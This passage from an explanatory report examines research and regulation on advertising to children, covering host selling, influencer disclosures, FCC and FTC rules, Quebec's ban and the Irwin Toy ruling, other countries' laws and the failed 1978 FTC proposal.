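Some studies do find that understanding advertising protects children. Robertson and Rossiter (1974) found that boys who understood the purpose of commercials wanted advertised products less. In their 2009 survey, Rozendaal and colleagues asked 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 how often they watched six programmes with a lot of advertising around them, and how often commercials made them want things such as toys, food or computer games. Children who watched the programmes more often also wanted such things more often. Neither recognising commercials nor understanding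 selling intent weakened this link at any age. Understanding persuasive intent weakened it in children aged 10 to 12 but strengthened it in younger ones. The researchers suggest that children under ten need all their attention to follow a commercial, so knowing about advertising only helps them take in the message.

This is the best evidence that persuasion knowledge can protect a child, but it is weak. The survey cannot establish cause and effect, since children who want a lot of toys may also choose to watch the programmes with the most toy commercials. The researchers tested six ways in which recognition or understanding might alter the link, and only this one was significant, at the 5% level. They also measured understanding with yes-or-no questions, which are easy to answer correctly.

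Well-timed reminders can help children think of what they know about advertising. In *Children's Advertising Literacy*, De Pauw (2018) reports two experiments on brands placed in television programmes and films, with 98 and 142 children aged eight to ten. A visual warning worked better than a spoken one, and it worked better before the programme than during it. In a study of a sponsored video blog, 240 children in the last two years of primary school did better with a lesson about advertising followed by a subtle reminder. These results concern whether children thought of what they knew, which does not guarantee that they resisted the advertising. However, Lin and colleagues cite a study in which people who received a disclosure and some teaching about advertising were less inclined to buy than people who received only the disclosure.

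Understanding advertising therefore seems most likely to help children of ten or older who grasp that an advertisement is meant to persuade them, have a reason to be critical of it and think of both before it influences them. Ordinary viewing seldom meets these conditions. Packer and colleagues conclude that reducing children's exposure to advertising would probably protect them better than labels or lessons about it.

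### A cut-off at 12 or 13

The claim that older children can defend themselves against advertising does not justify a cut-off at 12 or 13. Packer and colleagues found no threshold in the evidence that would support a limit at 12, and they recommend protecting teenagers as well. But the failure of cognitive defences is not enough to justify protecting teenagers, because advertising also persuades adults who fully understand it. If it were enough, a ban would have to cover everybody. Nairn accepts that her argument has implications for marketing to adults.

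Legislators who want to protect fifteen-year-olds therefore need another reason. One is that teenagers' self-control is still immature, although there is little evidence connecting this to advertising. Another is that the product is harmful. Nairn notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, set the age limit at 16 when it banned advertisements for foods high in fat, salt or sugar from programmes that particularly appeal to children.

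One can still argue for stricter rules below 12 on the grounds that it is unfair to persuade children who cannot tell that anyone is trying to. This argument applies whether or not recognising an advertisement would help them resist it, but the age limit it supports depends on the kind of advertising. Children who can spot a television commercial at five may still miss advertisements on a web page at ten, so an age limit that suits television may be too low for advertising that is harder to recognise.

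## What changes when a child trusts or likes the seller?

A child may doubt an announcer who praises a cereal but believe a cartoon character she has watched for years. Relational persuasion is influence through trust in, or attachment to, the persuader. It could weaken whatever defence children get from understanding advertising, because a child who knows someone is selling to her may not mind if she likes the seller.

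Early television advertisers used children's relationship with a show's host to sell to them. *Children's understanding of television advertising* (Kunkel, 1984) describes how a host would sometimes interrupt the show, deliver the sponsor's message and carry on without a camera cut. In the later form of host selling, a character from the programme appears in a separate commercial during the programme or just before or after it.

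### Cartoon characters selling cereal

For years the National Association of Broadcasters, to which almost all American television stations belonged, prohibited host selling in its guidelines, so researchers paid it little attention. That changed when an antitrust suit forced the association to drop the guidelines and some stations began to run such commercials. Kunkel found only one earlier experiment. Atkin (1975) showed children aged three to seven a commercial in which the Flintstones ate cereal. Some saw it during a Flintstones cartoon, and a quarter of those who remembered the cereal thought it had been part of the cartoon. Children who saw the commercial during a different programme were about equally confused, but host selling did make the children want the cereal more.

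*Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988) compared the same commercials shown after a cartoon with the same characters and after a cartoon with different ones. The experiment appears to be the one that Kunkel's 1984 dissertation describes in full. Kunkel showed 152 children in Los Angeles, aged four to five or seven to eight, an eleven-minute Flintstones or Smurfs cartoon, followed by a five-second announcement and a 30-second cereal commercial. For about half of the children, the commercial featured the characters they had just watched. The rest saw the Smurfs sell cereal after the Flintstones cartoon, or the Flintstones sell it after the Smurfs cartoon.

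Each child then retold the story using five photographs, four from the cartoon and one from the commercial. Kunkel counted a child as telling the commercial from the cartoon if she left out the commercial's photograph and showed that she knew it did not belong. Afterwards he asked directly whether that photograph came from the show, a commercial or something else. The children also rated the cereal, said whether they would ask their mothers to buy it, and chose among three brands.

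| Measure | Ages 4–5, same characters | Ages 4–5, different characters | Ages 7–8, same characters | Ages 7–8, different characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told them apart in the story task | 24% | 31% | 42% | 64% |
| Told them apart when asked directly | 76% | 91% | 85% | 97% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.94 | 4.61 | 4.23 |
| Willingness to ask for it (1 to 4) | 3.68 | 3.82 | 3.66 | 3.18 |
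| Chose the advertised brand | 58% | 53% | 76% | 69% |

Host selling made it harder for both age groups to tell the commercial from the programme. In the story task, the older children did worse by 22 percentage points and the younger ones by seven, although Kunkel had expected only the younger ones to have this trouble. The announcement before the commercial hardly helped, perhaps because it showed the same characters. Many children who had just told the commercial as part of the story still identified it correctly when asked. Kunkel suggests that some of them knew messages about products are called commercials but did not understand that a commercial is separate from the story.

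He found no effect of host selling on children's understanding of what he called persuasive intent. The children looked at pictures of a child buying the cereal, eating it and watching television, and pointed to what the commercial was mainly meant to get them to do. Buying was the best answer, so the task tested their understanding of selling intent. Only 24% of the younger children and 30% of the older ones chose buying at first, and most chose eating. Because so few answered correctly, host selling could not have reduced their understanding by much.

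The effect of host selling on attitudes depended on age. The older children liked the cereal more, and were more willing to ask for it, when the characters in the commercial matched those in the program. The younger children showed neither increase, but they rated the cereal 4.94 out of 5 without host selling, so their liking could hardly have risen. The difference between the age groups was statistically significant on both measures. Among the older children alone, the increase in willingness to ask would be just significant at the 5% level, and the increase in liking would fall just short. Host selling made little difference to which brand they chose.

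Atkin and Kunkel agree only in part. Atkin found that host selling increased desire without increasing confusion, whereas Kunkel found more confusion in both age groups and a better opinion of the product only among older children. Neither experiment shows why host selling works when it does. Kunkel's interviewers also knew which version each child had seen, and he measured attitudes minutes after the commercial rather than days later in a shop.

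Kunkel varied whether the character selling cereal had just been in the programme. His experiment is weaker evidence about affection than it may seem, because the children knew both sets of characters well, and those in the comparison group also watched a familiar character sell cereal. To find out how much attachment matters, a researcher has to compare children who are more and less attached to the same seller.

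### When the seller is a favourite YouTuber

Influencer marketing brings back the oldest form of host selling, in which the presenter delivers the sponsor's message inside the show. Researchers can also use it to study children's attachment to a presenter, because only some of the children watching a video will be fans.

*Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) tested whether understanding that a video was selling something affected a YouTuber's fans differently from other children. The researchers showed 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 a three-and-a-half-minute video in which Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers, cooks a named brand of fish fingers and repeatedly calls them healthy. Some of the children first saw a ten-second notice that the brand was paying him to advertise. The researchers also measured each child's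 para-social relationship with Knol by asking, for example, whether they wanted to be like him, wanted to meet him and would be sorry if he stopped making videos.

Just under half of the children who saw the notice could later recall what it had said. Compared with children who had seen no notice, these 28 understood the video's selling intent better by about 1.24 points on a six-point scale. Each additional point of understanding went with a rating of the brand that was 0.36 points lower. Multiplying the two figures gives the indirect effect, which is the change in brand attitude that the notice would produce through understanding. For the children as a whole it was −0.44 and not statistically significant, but it varied with the para-social relationship:

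| Para-social relationship | Score (1 to 6) | Indirect effect on brand attitude | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.55 | −0.99 | −1.72 to −0.22 |
| Moderate | 2.50 | −0.63 | −1.16 to −0.10 |
| Strong | 4.00 | −0.06 | −0.67 to 0.66 |

Children with a weak or moderate tie to Knol thought less of the brand when they understood that he was selling it. For those with a strong tie, understanding this made almost no difference. Boerman and van Reijmersdal suggest that these children trusted Knol and so felt no need to resist. If they are right, a child can have all the persuasion knowledge that age limits are meant to give her time to develop, and still not use it against someone she likes.

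The evidence for this is thin. Each extra point on the relationship scale reduced the effect by 0.38 points, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.79, so it barely excludes zero. The researchers tested whether the relationship changed the effect of three kinds of understanding on three attitudes, and found that it did in one of the nine cases. They did not find this for desire. Children who understood that Knol was selling fish fingers wanted them less for dinner, and the strength of their tie to him made no significant difference to this. For a regulator who worries about what children buy, desire may matter more than opinion of the brand.

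The main comparison was also no longer random, because it was between the 28 children who remembered the notice and 50 who had seen none. Children who remember a notice may be more attentive. The pattern was weaker but still held when the analysis included every child who had seen the notice. But the notice did not lower opinions of the brand overall, since the children who remembered it rated the brand 4.46 on average and those who had seen none rated it 4.45.

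The experiment also included few children with an intense attachment to Knol. About 60% never or almost never watched his videos, and a score of 4, which counted as a strong tie, corresponds to answering "yes, maybe" to questions about wanting to be like him. The experiment could have underestimated the effect of an intense attachment, or the pattern could disappear in a larger group.

Other research is mixed. Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite an experiment by Dekker and van Reijmersdal (2013) with a sponsored episode of *The Oprah Winfrey Show*. A disclosure made viewers less likely to accept Winfrey's claims about the product, but only if they did not already find her highly credible. This fits the result for Knol, although credibility is not the same as attachment. In De Jans, Cauberghe and Hudders (2018), however, a disclosure made young viewers dislike the advertising in a video, and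 they then trusted the influencer less, felt less connected to her and were less inclined to buy. In two studies of influencers promoting unhealthy food, children who saw a disclosure ate more of the advertised snack.

A child's strong bond with a seller may therefore protect the seller from suspicion, or the suspicion may weaken the bond. The outcome could depend on how long the relationship has lasted, since a disclosure on one video is minor compared with two years of watching. None of these experiments followed children long enough to find out.

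### The American rules on host selling

American regulators restricted host selling long before this research. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, issued a policy statement on children's television. According to the FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000), the statement described children as more trusting than adults and more vulnerable to commercial pitches, and called on the industry to eliminate host selling. The policy covers commercials that feature a show's character or host and air during or adjacent to that show. Broadcasters had already proposed a restriction on "host or hero selling", according to the court decision in *Action for Children's Television v. FCC*.

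The policy's status was less clear in the following decade. Kunkel wrote in 1984 that stations were technically free to use host selling now that the industry's guidelines had ended, and the FCC repealed its limits on the amount of advertising in children's programmes the same year. Congress restored limits in the Children's Television Act of 1990, which allows 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The Senate's report on the Act endorsed the policy against host selling.

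In 1991 the FCC applied these limits to programmes for children aged 12 and under, and defined a programme-length commercial as a programme associated with a product, in which commercials for that product appear. The whole programme then counts as advertising, so a half-hour cartoon about toy cars with one 30-second commercial for the cars becomes 30 minutes of commercial time, far above the limit. *Program-Length Commercials*, a University of Oregon teaching page, explains that the definition also covers commercials just before or after the programme, unless at least 60 seconds of unrelated material separate them from it.

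The host-selling policy depends on which character appears in a commercial, while the rule on programme-length commercials depends on which product is advertised. If a cartoon tiger advertises yoghurt during his own show, that is host selling even if the show has nothing to do with yoghurt. If a commercial for toy cars airs during a cartoon about those cars, the cartoon becomes a programme-length commercial even if none of its characters appear in the commercial.

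Under the 1991 definition, companies could still make programmes about their toys, as long as the commercials for those toys ran elsewhere. Kunkel's experiment offers slight evidence that a programme may promote a product without a commercial for it. Of the 17 younger children who watched the Smurfs cartoon followed by the Flintstones commercial, eight chose the Smurfs' cereal and seven chose the advertised Flintstones cereal. The numbers are tiny, though, and the Flintstones cartoon had no such effect.

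The FCC extended the host-selling policy to websites in 2004. Broadcasters could no longer show a web address during a children's programme, or in the commercials, if the site used the programme's characters to sell things. If the address appeared during the programme itself, the site also had to offer substantial non-commercial content, not exist mainly to sell, and label its commercial sections clearly. The page that viewers reached first could not contain advertising or a link to a shop.

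Broadcasters objected that the host-selling part went too far, because it seemed to ban the sale of any merchandise with a character on it, even in a clearly marked shop. The industry and children's advocates then negotiated a compromise, which the FCC adopted in 2006. *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) limits the rule to pages devoted mainly to free content about the programme or its character, which may not sell products featuring the character or use the character to sell. The rule exempts other companies' sites, as well as pages about several characters from several programmes. Lasar Letter reported that Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein asked why pages with several characters should be exempt.

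The FCC kept the restriction on the grounds that young children trust a programme's characters and advertisers can unfairly exploit that trust. Of the reasons behind these rules, this comes closest to a theory of relational persuasion. On this view, advertisers do wrong by using the relationship, which is a different complaint from saying that children mistake commercials for programmes. Kunkel's results support the complaint about confusion more clearly than the one about trust.

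The FCC has enforced these rules over very small details. Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Admonishes TV Station for Including Commercial Website Address in Children's Program* (2015) describes a station that showed a commercial website's address once, for less than a second, in the closing credits. The FCC ruled this a violation but imposed no fine.

A much larger case began in 2018, when stations across the country ran a commercial for a Hot Wheels toy garage during *Team Hot Wheels*, a programme about the same toys. The commercial appeared 11 times in eight episodes. TV Technology's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations* reports that the FCC confirmed fines against the stations in September 2024, including $2,652,000 for Sinclair, a large owner of television stations. Sinclair blamed a miscommunication. In June 2025 it settled for $500,000 in an agreement that also renewed many of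 its licences (Communications Daily, *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000*, 2025).

Brendan Carr voted for the proposed fine in 2022 but opposed the final order in 2024 because it counted each showing as a separate violation. He chaired the FCC by the time of the settlement. Christopher Terry, a professor of media law, told Communications Daily that the settlement looked like a "sweetheart deal" for a repeat offender. The dispute was about the size of the penalty. The FCC only had to show that the commercial had run during the programme, not that it had influenced any child.

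### Paying to call Santa Claus

Around 1990, American children could also telephone a character. Companies set up pay-per-call lines, usually on numbers beginning with 900, and advertised some of them to children with an invitation to call Santa Claus or Popeye. The child typically heard a recording, and a per-minute charge appeared on the household's telephone bill. She could call without money or an adult's help, and her parents might learn of the call only when the bill arrived.

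The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought cases against several of the companies, including Audio Communications, Teleline and Phone Programs, and settled them through consent orders in the early 1990s. It relied on its power to stop unfair practices, which it can use without showing that an advertisement contained anything false. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

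The phone lines fit this test well. Each bill might be small, but small losses to many households add up to a substantial injury. Young children could not be expected to understand that a call to Santa cost money by the minute, and the parents who had to pay had no reasonable way to control the charges. It would be hard to argue that the benefit of hearing a recorded message outweighed this harm.

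Congress went further in the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992, which required the FTC to write rules for the whole pay-per-call business. The FTC's 1993 rule bans companies from directing advertisements for these lines to children under 12, unless the service is genuinely educational. An advertisement counts as directed to children under 12 if they make up more than half of a programme's audience or a magazine's readership. If there are no reliable audience figures, the FTC considers where the advertisement appeared and features such as its characters, language and subject.

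The rule protects older children less. Advertisements directed mainly to people under 18 must state that callers need a parent's permission. Most calls must begin with a free message that gives the price and lets the caller hang up without paying. The rule also bans advertisements that emit dialling tones, which could place the call if a child held the telephone to the television.

Under the FTC's unfairness theory, the injury was the unexpected bill. Santa Claus and Popeye mattered because they drew children to a service that charged their parents. The FTC did not need to decide whether it is wrong to make money from a child's belief in Santa, or whether a child who loved Popeye was easier to persuade.

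### What the rules left out

The broadcasting rules limit when a character may advertise to children, but they don't address a child's attachment to the character. A girl who has watched the same cartoon dog for two years is presumably as fond of him an hour after the programme as during it, but by then he may advertise to her. The rules depend on a programme having a beginning and an end, which would be hard to find in a conversation with a chatbot. They also cover only broadcasters and cable operators, so they don't apply to a YouTuber who praises fish fingers in his own video. American influencers mainly have to disclose that a company is paying them.

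Regulators therefore never measured or restricted affection that builds up over months. They also never had to consider a character that could reply to a child. Broadcast characters could not reply, and a recorded Santa said the same thing to every caller. *Fancying the New Rich and Famous*, a study of adolescents and influencers, cites the argument that social media strengthen the sense of interaction because followers can respond to what a media figure posts. But a YouTuber with two million followers cannot hold a separate conversation with each of them.

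The pay-per-call rule came closest to covering conversation, but it mostly governs the advertisement, the price and the bill. It barely covers what the character may say once the paid part of the call has begun. A free line on which Popeye asked children about their families and recommended a brand of spinach would not have counted as a pay-per-call service.

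## On what grounds was advertising to children banned?

The American rules on programme hosts and telephone lines left most advertising to children legal. Quebec banned nearly all of it in 1980, and Sweden banned it on television in 1991. Supporters of such bans gave five reasons: children cannot recognise persuasion, sellers exploit their trust and inexperience, the advertised products are harmful, advertising sets children against their parents' authority and budget, and childhood should be free of commerce. Campaigners and legislators usually gave several of these together, although each supports a different rule.

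### The five grounds

The claim that young children cannot recognise persuasion had the most research behind it. It was a main conclusion of a 1981 FTC staff report, written at the end of a failed attempt to restrict television advertising to children in the United States. The APA task force also relied on it in 2004. If this were the only ground, a ban should end at the age when children can recognise persuasion, and it should cover advertisements for apples as well as sweets.

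The complaint that sellers exploit children's trust and inexperience applies even to children who recognize advertising. The Office de la protection du consommateur, Quebec's consumer protection agency, explained the reasons for the province's ban in its *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025). The agency quotes a textbook by Nicole L'Heureux and Marc Lacoursière, who write that children are credulous, have trouble telling the real from the fictional and cannot judge what advertised goods are worth. A ten-year-old may know that a commercial is meant to sell her a toy car and still not know whether the car is worth forty dollars.

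L'Heureux and Lacoursière also describe harm to families. They write that advertising to children makes the poor poorer and undermines parents' authority, and that advertisers should address the adults who will pay, since children have no income. These harms hardly depend on how well a child understands advertising. A twelve-year-old who sees through a commercial may still want the trainers, and she is probably better than a five-year-old at pressuring her parents to buy them.

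L'Heureux and Lacoursière do not include harm from the products themselves in their list of reasons. Public health campaigners made that argument, mostly later and mostly about food. They have to show that a product is bad for children and that advertising leads children to consume more of it, but not that children misunderstand the advertisement.

The idea that childhood should be free of commerce is harder to attribute to anyone in Quebec. The Mouvement pour l'abolition de la publicité destinée aux enfants, founded in 1971, came closest. According to *The effects of Quebec's legislation prohibiting advertising intended for children* (1985), a report by a federal-provincial committee, it and other consumers' groups argued that children have neither the ability nor the economic power to be consumers in their own right. On that view, sellers should not address children at all. Farida Shaheed,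 then the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, went further in 2014, when she recommended banning all advertising to children under 12 and all commercial advertising in schools. No experiment could settle whether she was right, because her claim is about what childhood ought to be like.

### What Quebec's law forbids

Quebec had regulated advertising to children under 13 since 1971, but consumer groups wanted a total ban. They made their case to the legislature when it revised the Consumer Protection Act in 1976, and both the government and the opposition agreed. The new Act passed in December 1978 and came into force on 30 April 1980.

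Section 248 forbids commercial advertising "directed at persons under thirteen years of age", apart from exceptions set out in regulations. It covers every medium and applies to everyone involved, including those who prepare, distribute or broadcast an advertisement. The Act defines an advertisement as a message intended to promote goods, a service or an organisation in Quebec, whether or not anyone paid for it. The Office de la protection du consommateur therefore thinks that an influencer who urges followers to buy something may be advertising even without a sponsor.

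Section 249 sets out how to decide whether an advertisement is directed at children. One has to consider its context, and in particular three factors:

- the nature and intended purpose of the goods,
- the manner of presentation,
- the time and place at which the advertisement appears.

Suppose a company advertises a packet dessert. Families buy it, so the product alone does not show whether the advertisement is aimed at children. If a cartoon rabbit bounces on the dessert and the commercial runs on a Saturday morning, the other two factors suggest that it is. The company also cannot escape the ban just by choosing a programme for the whole family, because under section 249 a mixed or older audience creates no presumption that the advertisement is meant for adults.

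The consumer office turned these factors into audience tests, rules that apply only where children make up a set share of the audience. Advertisements aimed mainly at children could not run in a programme if 5% or more of its viewers were aged 2 to 11. Advertisements aimed at both children and adults could run only if that share was below 15%. Above that level, advertisers could address only adults and had to avoid arousing children's interest in the product. The office took its age bands from the audience figures, which grouped twelve-year-olds with teenagers, so it could not measure the whole group that the law protects.

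Quebec's ban applies regardless of the quality of the product. The Office de la protection du consommateur says that a children's advertisement for spring water would be as illegal as one for a sugary drink. Educational advertising is legal under certain conditions, but a company's logo or mascot counts as commercial. In 1984 McDonald's could not show a commercial in Quebec in which Ronald McDonald told children to wear seat belts. The federal-provincial committee called this sort of result an inconsistency, but it fits the view that companies should not address children at all. It would be odd if the law were aimed only at harmful products.

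The regulations exempt children's magazines, announcements of children's shows, and shop windows, displays, packaging and labels, all subject to conditions. Option consommateurs, a Quebec consumer group, says in *Advertising* that people might often feel there is no ban. None of the five grounds explains these exemptions well. A child is probably no better at recognising persuasion on a cereal box than in a commercial, and the box is in front of her parents when she asks for it.

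### *Irwin Toy*: why advertising counted as protected expression

Irwin Toy, a toy company that advertised heavily to children, asked the courts to strike down sections 248 and 249. It first argued that Quebec was really regulating television, which is a federal matter. The judges rejected this because the law covers all media. The company also relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which has protected freedom of expression since 1982. Quebec's Court of Appeal accepted that argument and found the ban unjustified. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision by three judges to two on 27 April 1989, in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)*.

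All five judges agreed that the ban restricted freedom of expression. The court treated any activity that tries to convey a meaning as expression, including toy commercials. The restriction was also intentional, since Quebec's purpose was to keep a particular kind of message from children.

The court had explained why commercial messages deserve protection a few months earlier, in *Ford v. Quebec*, a case about a ban on English in commercial signs. York University's *Commercial Expression* (2001), a set of teaching materials, reprints long extracts from both judgments. In *Ford*, the court said that commercial expression protects listeners as well as speakers and helps people make informed economic choices, which it considered part of personal autonomy. This reasoning fits an adult comparing prices much better than a four-year-old watching a doll commercial. The judges in *Irwin Toy* still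 treated children's advertising as protected expression, and considered the audience when they asked whether Quebec could justify the restriction.

The Charter allows reasonable limits on the freedoms it protects. Under the court's test in *R. v. Oakes*, a government must show that its aim is pressing and substantial and that the measure is rationally connected to it. The measure must also impair the freedom as little as possible, and its harmful effects must not outweigh the aim. The majority, Chief Justice Dickson and Justices Lamer and Wilson, found that Quebec's ban passed this test.

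### The evidence and the age of 13

The majority relied heavily on the FTC staff report of 1981, which concluded that children aged two to six cannot tell fact from fiction or advertisements from programmes, and that they believe advertising messages completely. The majority inferred that television advertising aimed at young children is manipulative whatever its content.

The report was published three years after the law it helped to uphold. The court held that a government may not invent a new purpose for a law after the law is passed, but may use the best current evidence to show that the original purpose is still pressing.

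The FTC staff had studied young children and television, whereas Quebec's law protected children up to 12 in every medium. The majority considered it reasonable to extend the conclusion to other media, but gave little evidence for this in the passages that York University reprints. It discussed the older children at more length. Quebec had filed several studies with different estimates of when children come to understand advertising as well as adults do, ranging from seven to adolescence. From these, the Court of Appeal had concluded that only a ban protecting children of six or younger was justified.

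The majority agreed that the evidence was strongest for the youngest children, but thought a legislature could protect more than the most clearly vulnerable group, as long as it made a reasonable judgement about where to draw the line. It reasoned that if scientists disagree, a court that moved the line would only replace one estimate with another. Evidence that a clear majority of an age group needs protection can help show that the legislature defined the group reasonably.

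The judges were more willing to defer because Quebec was weighing the claims of advertisers, and of people who want commercial information, against those of children and parents. The majority thought that elected legislators should make such choices. When the state prosecutes someone, by contrast, it is that person's only opponent, and a court can assess fairly confidently whether a less drastic measure would have worked. The York University materials question this distinction, since the state also acts as an opponent when it threatens a business with fines and imprisonment.

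The majority concluded that children up to 13 "are manipulated by commercial advertising", although it had just acknowledged that opinion was divided about older children. Later research helps the majority's case, because many twelve-year-olds still do not understand that advertising is meant to persuade them. But if it is enough for children to understand that advertising is meant to sell them things, 13 looks too high. The majority also objected to advertisers inciting children to make their parents buy things. That objection applies to twelve-year-olds whatever they understand about advertising, and it might have supported the age limit better than the disputed studies did.

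### Why a total ban passed

The majority again used the FTC staff report, this time to explain how a total ban could count as impairing expression as little as possible. FTC staff had considered milder measures. They rejected rules about the content of commercials because such rules cannot help a child who does not recognise that a commercial is trying to persuade her, and they concluded that only a ban would work.

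The same authors had advised against a ban because they thought it impracticable. When they looked for programmes that a ban could cover, they found only one on network television whose audience was more than 30% young children. A 20% threshold would have removed advertising from many programmes with mostly older viewers and still missed many that young children watched.

According to the majority, Quebec had solved this problem by considering the product and the style of the commercial as well as the audience, so it did not have to ban all advertising during a programme. A cartoon could carry commercials for washing powder but not for dolls. Advertisers who were unsure could ask a committee of the consumer office for an opinion before broadcasting.

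Irwin Toy argued that the industry's own code was a less restrictive alternative to a ban. Canadian broadcasters had needed to follow the code since 1973 to keep their licences. It required truthful claims about features such as a toy's size and speed, recommended against advertising to preschoolers, and barred children's programme characters from promoting products. The majority accepted that milder options existed for a government with more modest aims. But if advertising to children is inherently manipulative, truthful commercials are manipulative too, so Quebec could reasonably decide that only a ban would be enough.

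The majority readily found that the ban met the rest of the test. Companies could still advertise toys to parents, and the majority saw their real complaint as lost revenue, which meant only that they would need new marketing strategies.

### The dissent

Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, would have struck the ban down. He believed that only urgent and compelling reasons can justify suppressing expression, and only as far and for as long as protecting the community requires. He did not think anyone had shown that advertising put children's welfare at risk. He also thought a total ban on advertising to children below an arbitrary age was disproportionate, because it made no attempt to separate harmful advertising from the rest.

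McIntyre's deeper objection was to the form of the argument. He observed that governments and other authorities usually defend censorship as good for the people they keep in ignorance. The early church restricted access to the scriptures on this basis. Others opposed public education, and held back women's education by arguing that knowledge would make women dissatisfied with their place in society. McIntyre called a ban on toy commercials "a small abandonment of a principle of vital importance", and would have rejected it even if somebody had proved that advertising harmed some children.

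In McIntyre's historical examples, the authorities wrongly treated people as incapable of judging for themselves. A four-year-old cannot judge a commercial, so the comparison fails for the children about whom the evidence was strongest. It works better for twelve-year-olds, many of whom can explain what advertising is for. McIntyre also exposed a weakness in the majority's deference to the legislature. The York University materials include the question of whether a vulnerable audience is any audience that a legislature calls vulnerable, and whether people who see tobacco advertising would qualify. The majority required a reasonable assessment of the evidence, which sets some limit, but it did not say how weak the evidence could be.

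### How different grounds lead to different rules

Sweden first allowed advertising on its own terrestrial television channels in 1991, and banned commercials aimed at children under 12 from the start. It also banned advertising immediately before and after children's programmes. Swedish authorities defended this mainly on grounds of fair play, arguing that people should be able to recognise advertising and that young children can't. Swedish law also bars characters who are prominent in children's programmes from all television commercials, whereas the American host-selling policy applies only during and around the character's own programme.

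The best-known research supporting the Swedish age limit is a 1994 review by the sociologist Erling Bjurström for the country's consumer agency. He concluded that some children can tell commercials from programmes at three or four, but that nearly all can do so only at about ten, and that children cannot be counted on to understand advertising more fully until about 12. He arrived at a higher age than psychologists usually reported from much the same studies because he asked when practically all children understand, rather than when most do. The review came three years after the ban, so it can support the age limit but cannot have been the reason for it.

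Chile's food law, in force since 2016, bans advertising to children under 14 for food and drink high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, on the grounds that these products are harmful. The law led manufacturers to remove cartoon characters from boxes of sugary cereal. Britain's rules of January 2026 have a similar basis but apply whether or not an advertisement is aimed at children.

| Law | Whom it protects | Where it applies | Products |
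|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1980 | Children under 13 | All media, with exemptions such as packaging and shop displays | Any |
| Sweden, 1991 | Children under 12 | Television | Any |
| Chile, 2016 | Children under 14 | All media, and packaging | Food and drink high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories |
| Britain, 2026 | Children, by limiting what everyone sees | Television before 9 p.m., and paid online advertising at any hour | Less healthy food and drink |

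Canada has both approaches. Outside Quebec, an industry code described by LexBlog allows food companies to advertise to children under 13 if the product meets nutrition criteria. Ad Standards (2021), the country's advertising self-regulator, says a code for children's food advertising applies in any medium. A spring water commercial aimed at children would presumably be acceptable in Toronto, but it is illegal in Montreal.

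If the aim is to prevent harm, a company can comply by making its recipe healthier, but that makes no difference if the aim is to stop people from manipulating children. Preventing harm is also no reason to end protection at a particular age, because sugar is bad for adults too. That helps to explain why the British rules restrict advertising that mostly adults see.

### Objections and replies

Advertisers told the federal-provincial committee that keeping children away from all advertising would confine them to a "ghetto". They argued that advertising is part of social and economic life, and that children can learn to be critical of it only by seeing it. This adds an educational claim to the argument in *Ford* that commercial information has value. The majority in *Irwin Toy* replied that the information could still reach the family through the parents. The educational claim is weak, since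 heavy viewers understood commercials no better than other children. Children in Quebec could also still see plenty of advertising on American channels. The advertisers cited this as proof that the ban did not work, but it is hard to reconcile with their complaint that the ban kept children from learning about advertising.

Another objection is that parents should decide what their children see, and can refuse to buy what the children ask for. Supporters of the ban replied that parents are the real purchasers, so a company that wants to sell a toy should persuade them, and the ban stops it from using the child to pressure them. This is a good reply on behalf of parents who resent being pestered, but it does not help parents who would be happy for their child to watch toy commercials, because the law makes that decision for every family.

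The broadcasters' main objection was that advertising pays for children's programmes. Télé-Métropole, a private station in Montreal, said it wanted to make these programmes but could not do so profitably, because the advertising it could still show was not meant for the children watching. Two private stations in the city together broadcast 30.5 hours of children's programmes a week in 1979 but only 15.5 in 1983, though the ban may not explain the whole fall.

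The committee answered part of this objection. Private stations had replaced the children's programmes with family programmes, which seemed to earn more from advertising, so the committee saw no real loss of revenue. The CBC, the public broadcaster, had removed advertising from its children's programmes in 1975 and kept making many of them. A federal fund also supported new children's productions, but private French-language stations made little use of it.

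These replies show that the ban did not ruin the broadcasters and that children's television can exist without advertising, but not that children in Montreal had as much to watch as before. A government that bans the advertising may have to pay for the programmes itself. Sweden had less to lose because its public broadcaster was making children's programmes long before the country's own channels could sell advertising.

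## Why did the attempted ban in the United States fail?

In 1978, the year Quebec passed its ban, the Federal Trade Commission proposed to restrict television advertising to children across the United States. It gave up three years later without adopting a rule. By then its staff had concluded that children aged six and under can't understand or evaluate advertising, but had found no workable way to protect them. Congress had also turned against the agency. People who took part have disagreed ever since about how much the politics mattered.

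### The petitions and the proposal

The campaigners who started the proceeding asked for less than the FTC later proposed. According to *The FTC and Children's Advertising* (1978), Action for Children's Television petitioned for a ban on televised candy advertisements aimed at children, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest wanted the same for sugary snacks. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration supported action because of the long-term risk to children's teeth.

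The FTC staff responded with a 346-page report, and on 27 April 1978 the agency published a proposal in three parts, which Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, sets out:

1. A ban on television advertising for any product if it was aimed at children too young to know that it was selling something, or if such children made up a significant share of the audience. At first this meant children under eight.
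2. A ban on advertising the foods most harmful to teeth to audiences with a significant proportion of older children, aged 8 to 11.
3. A requirement that companies advertising other sugary foods to these older children also pay for nutritional or health messages.

The agency also invited comments on milder measures, such as warnings inside advertisements and limits on their number. Tracy Westen, who was in charge of developing the proceeding, writes in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that one option was to restrict host selling.

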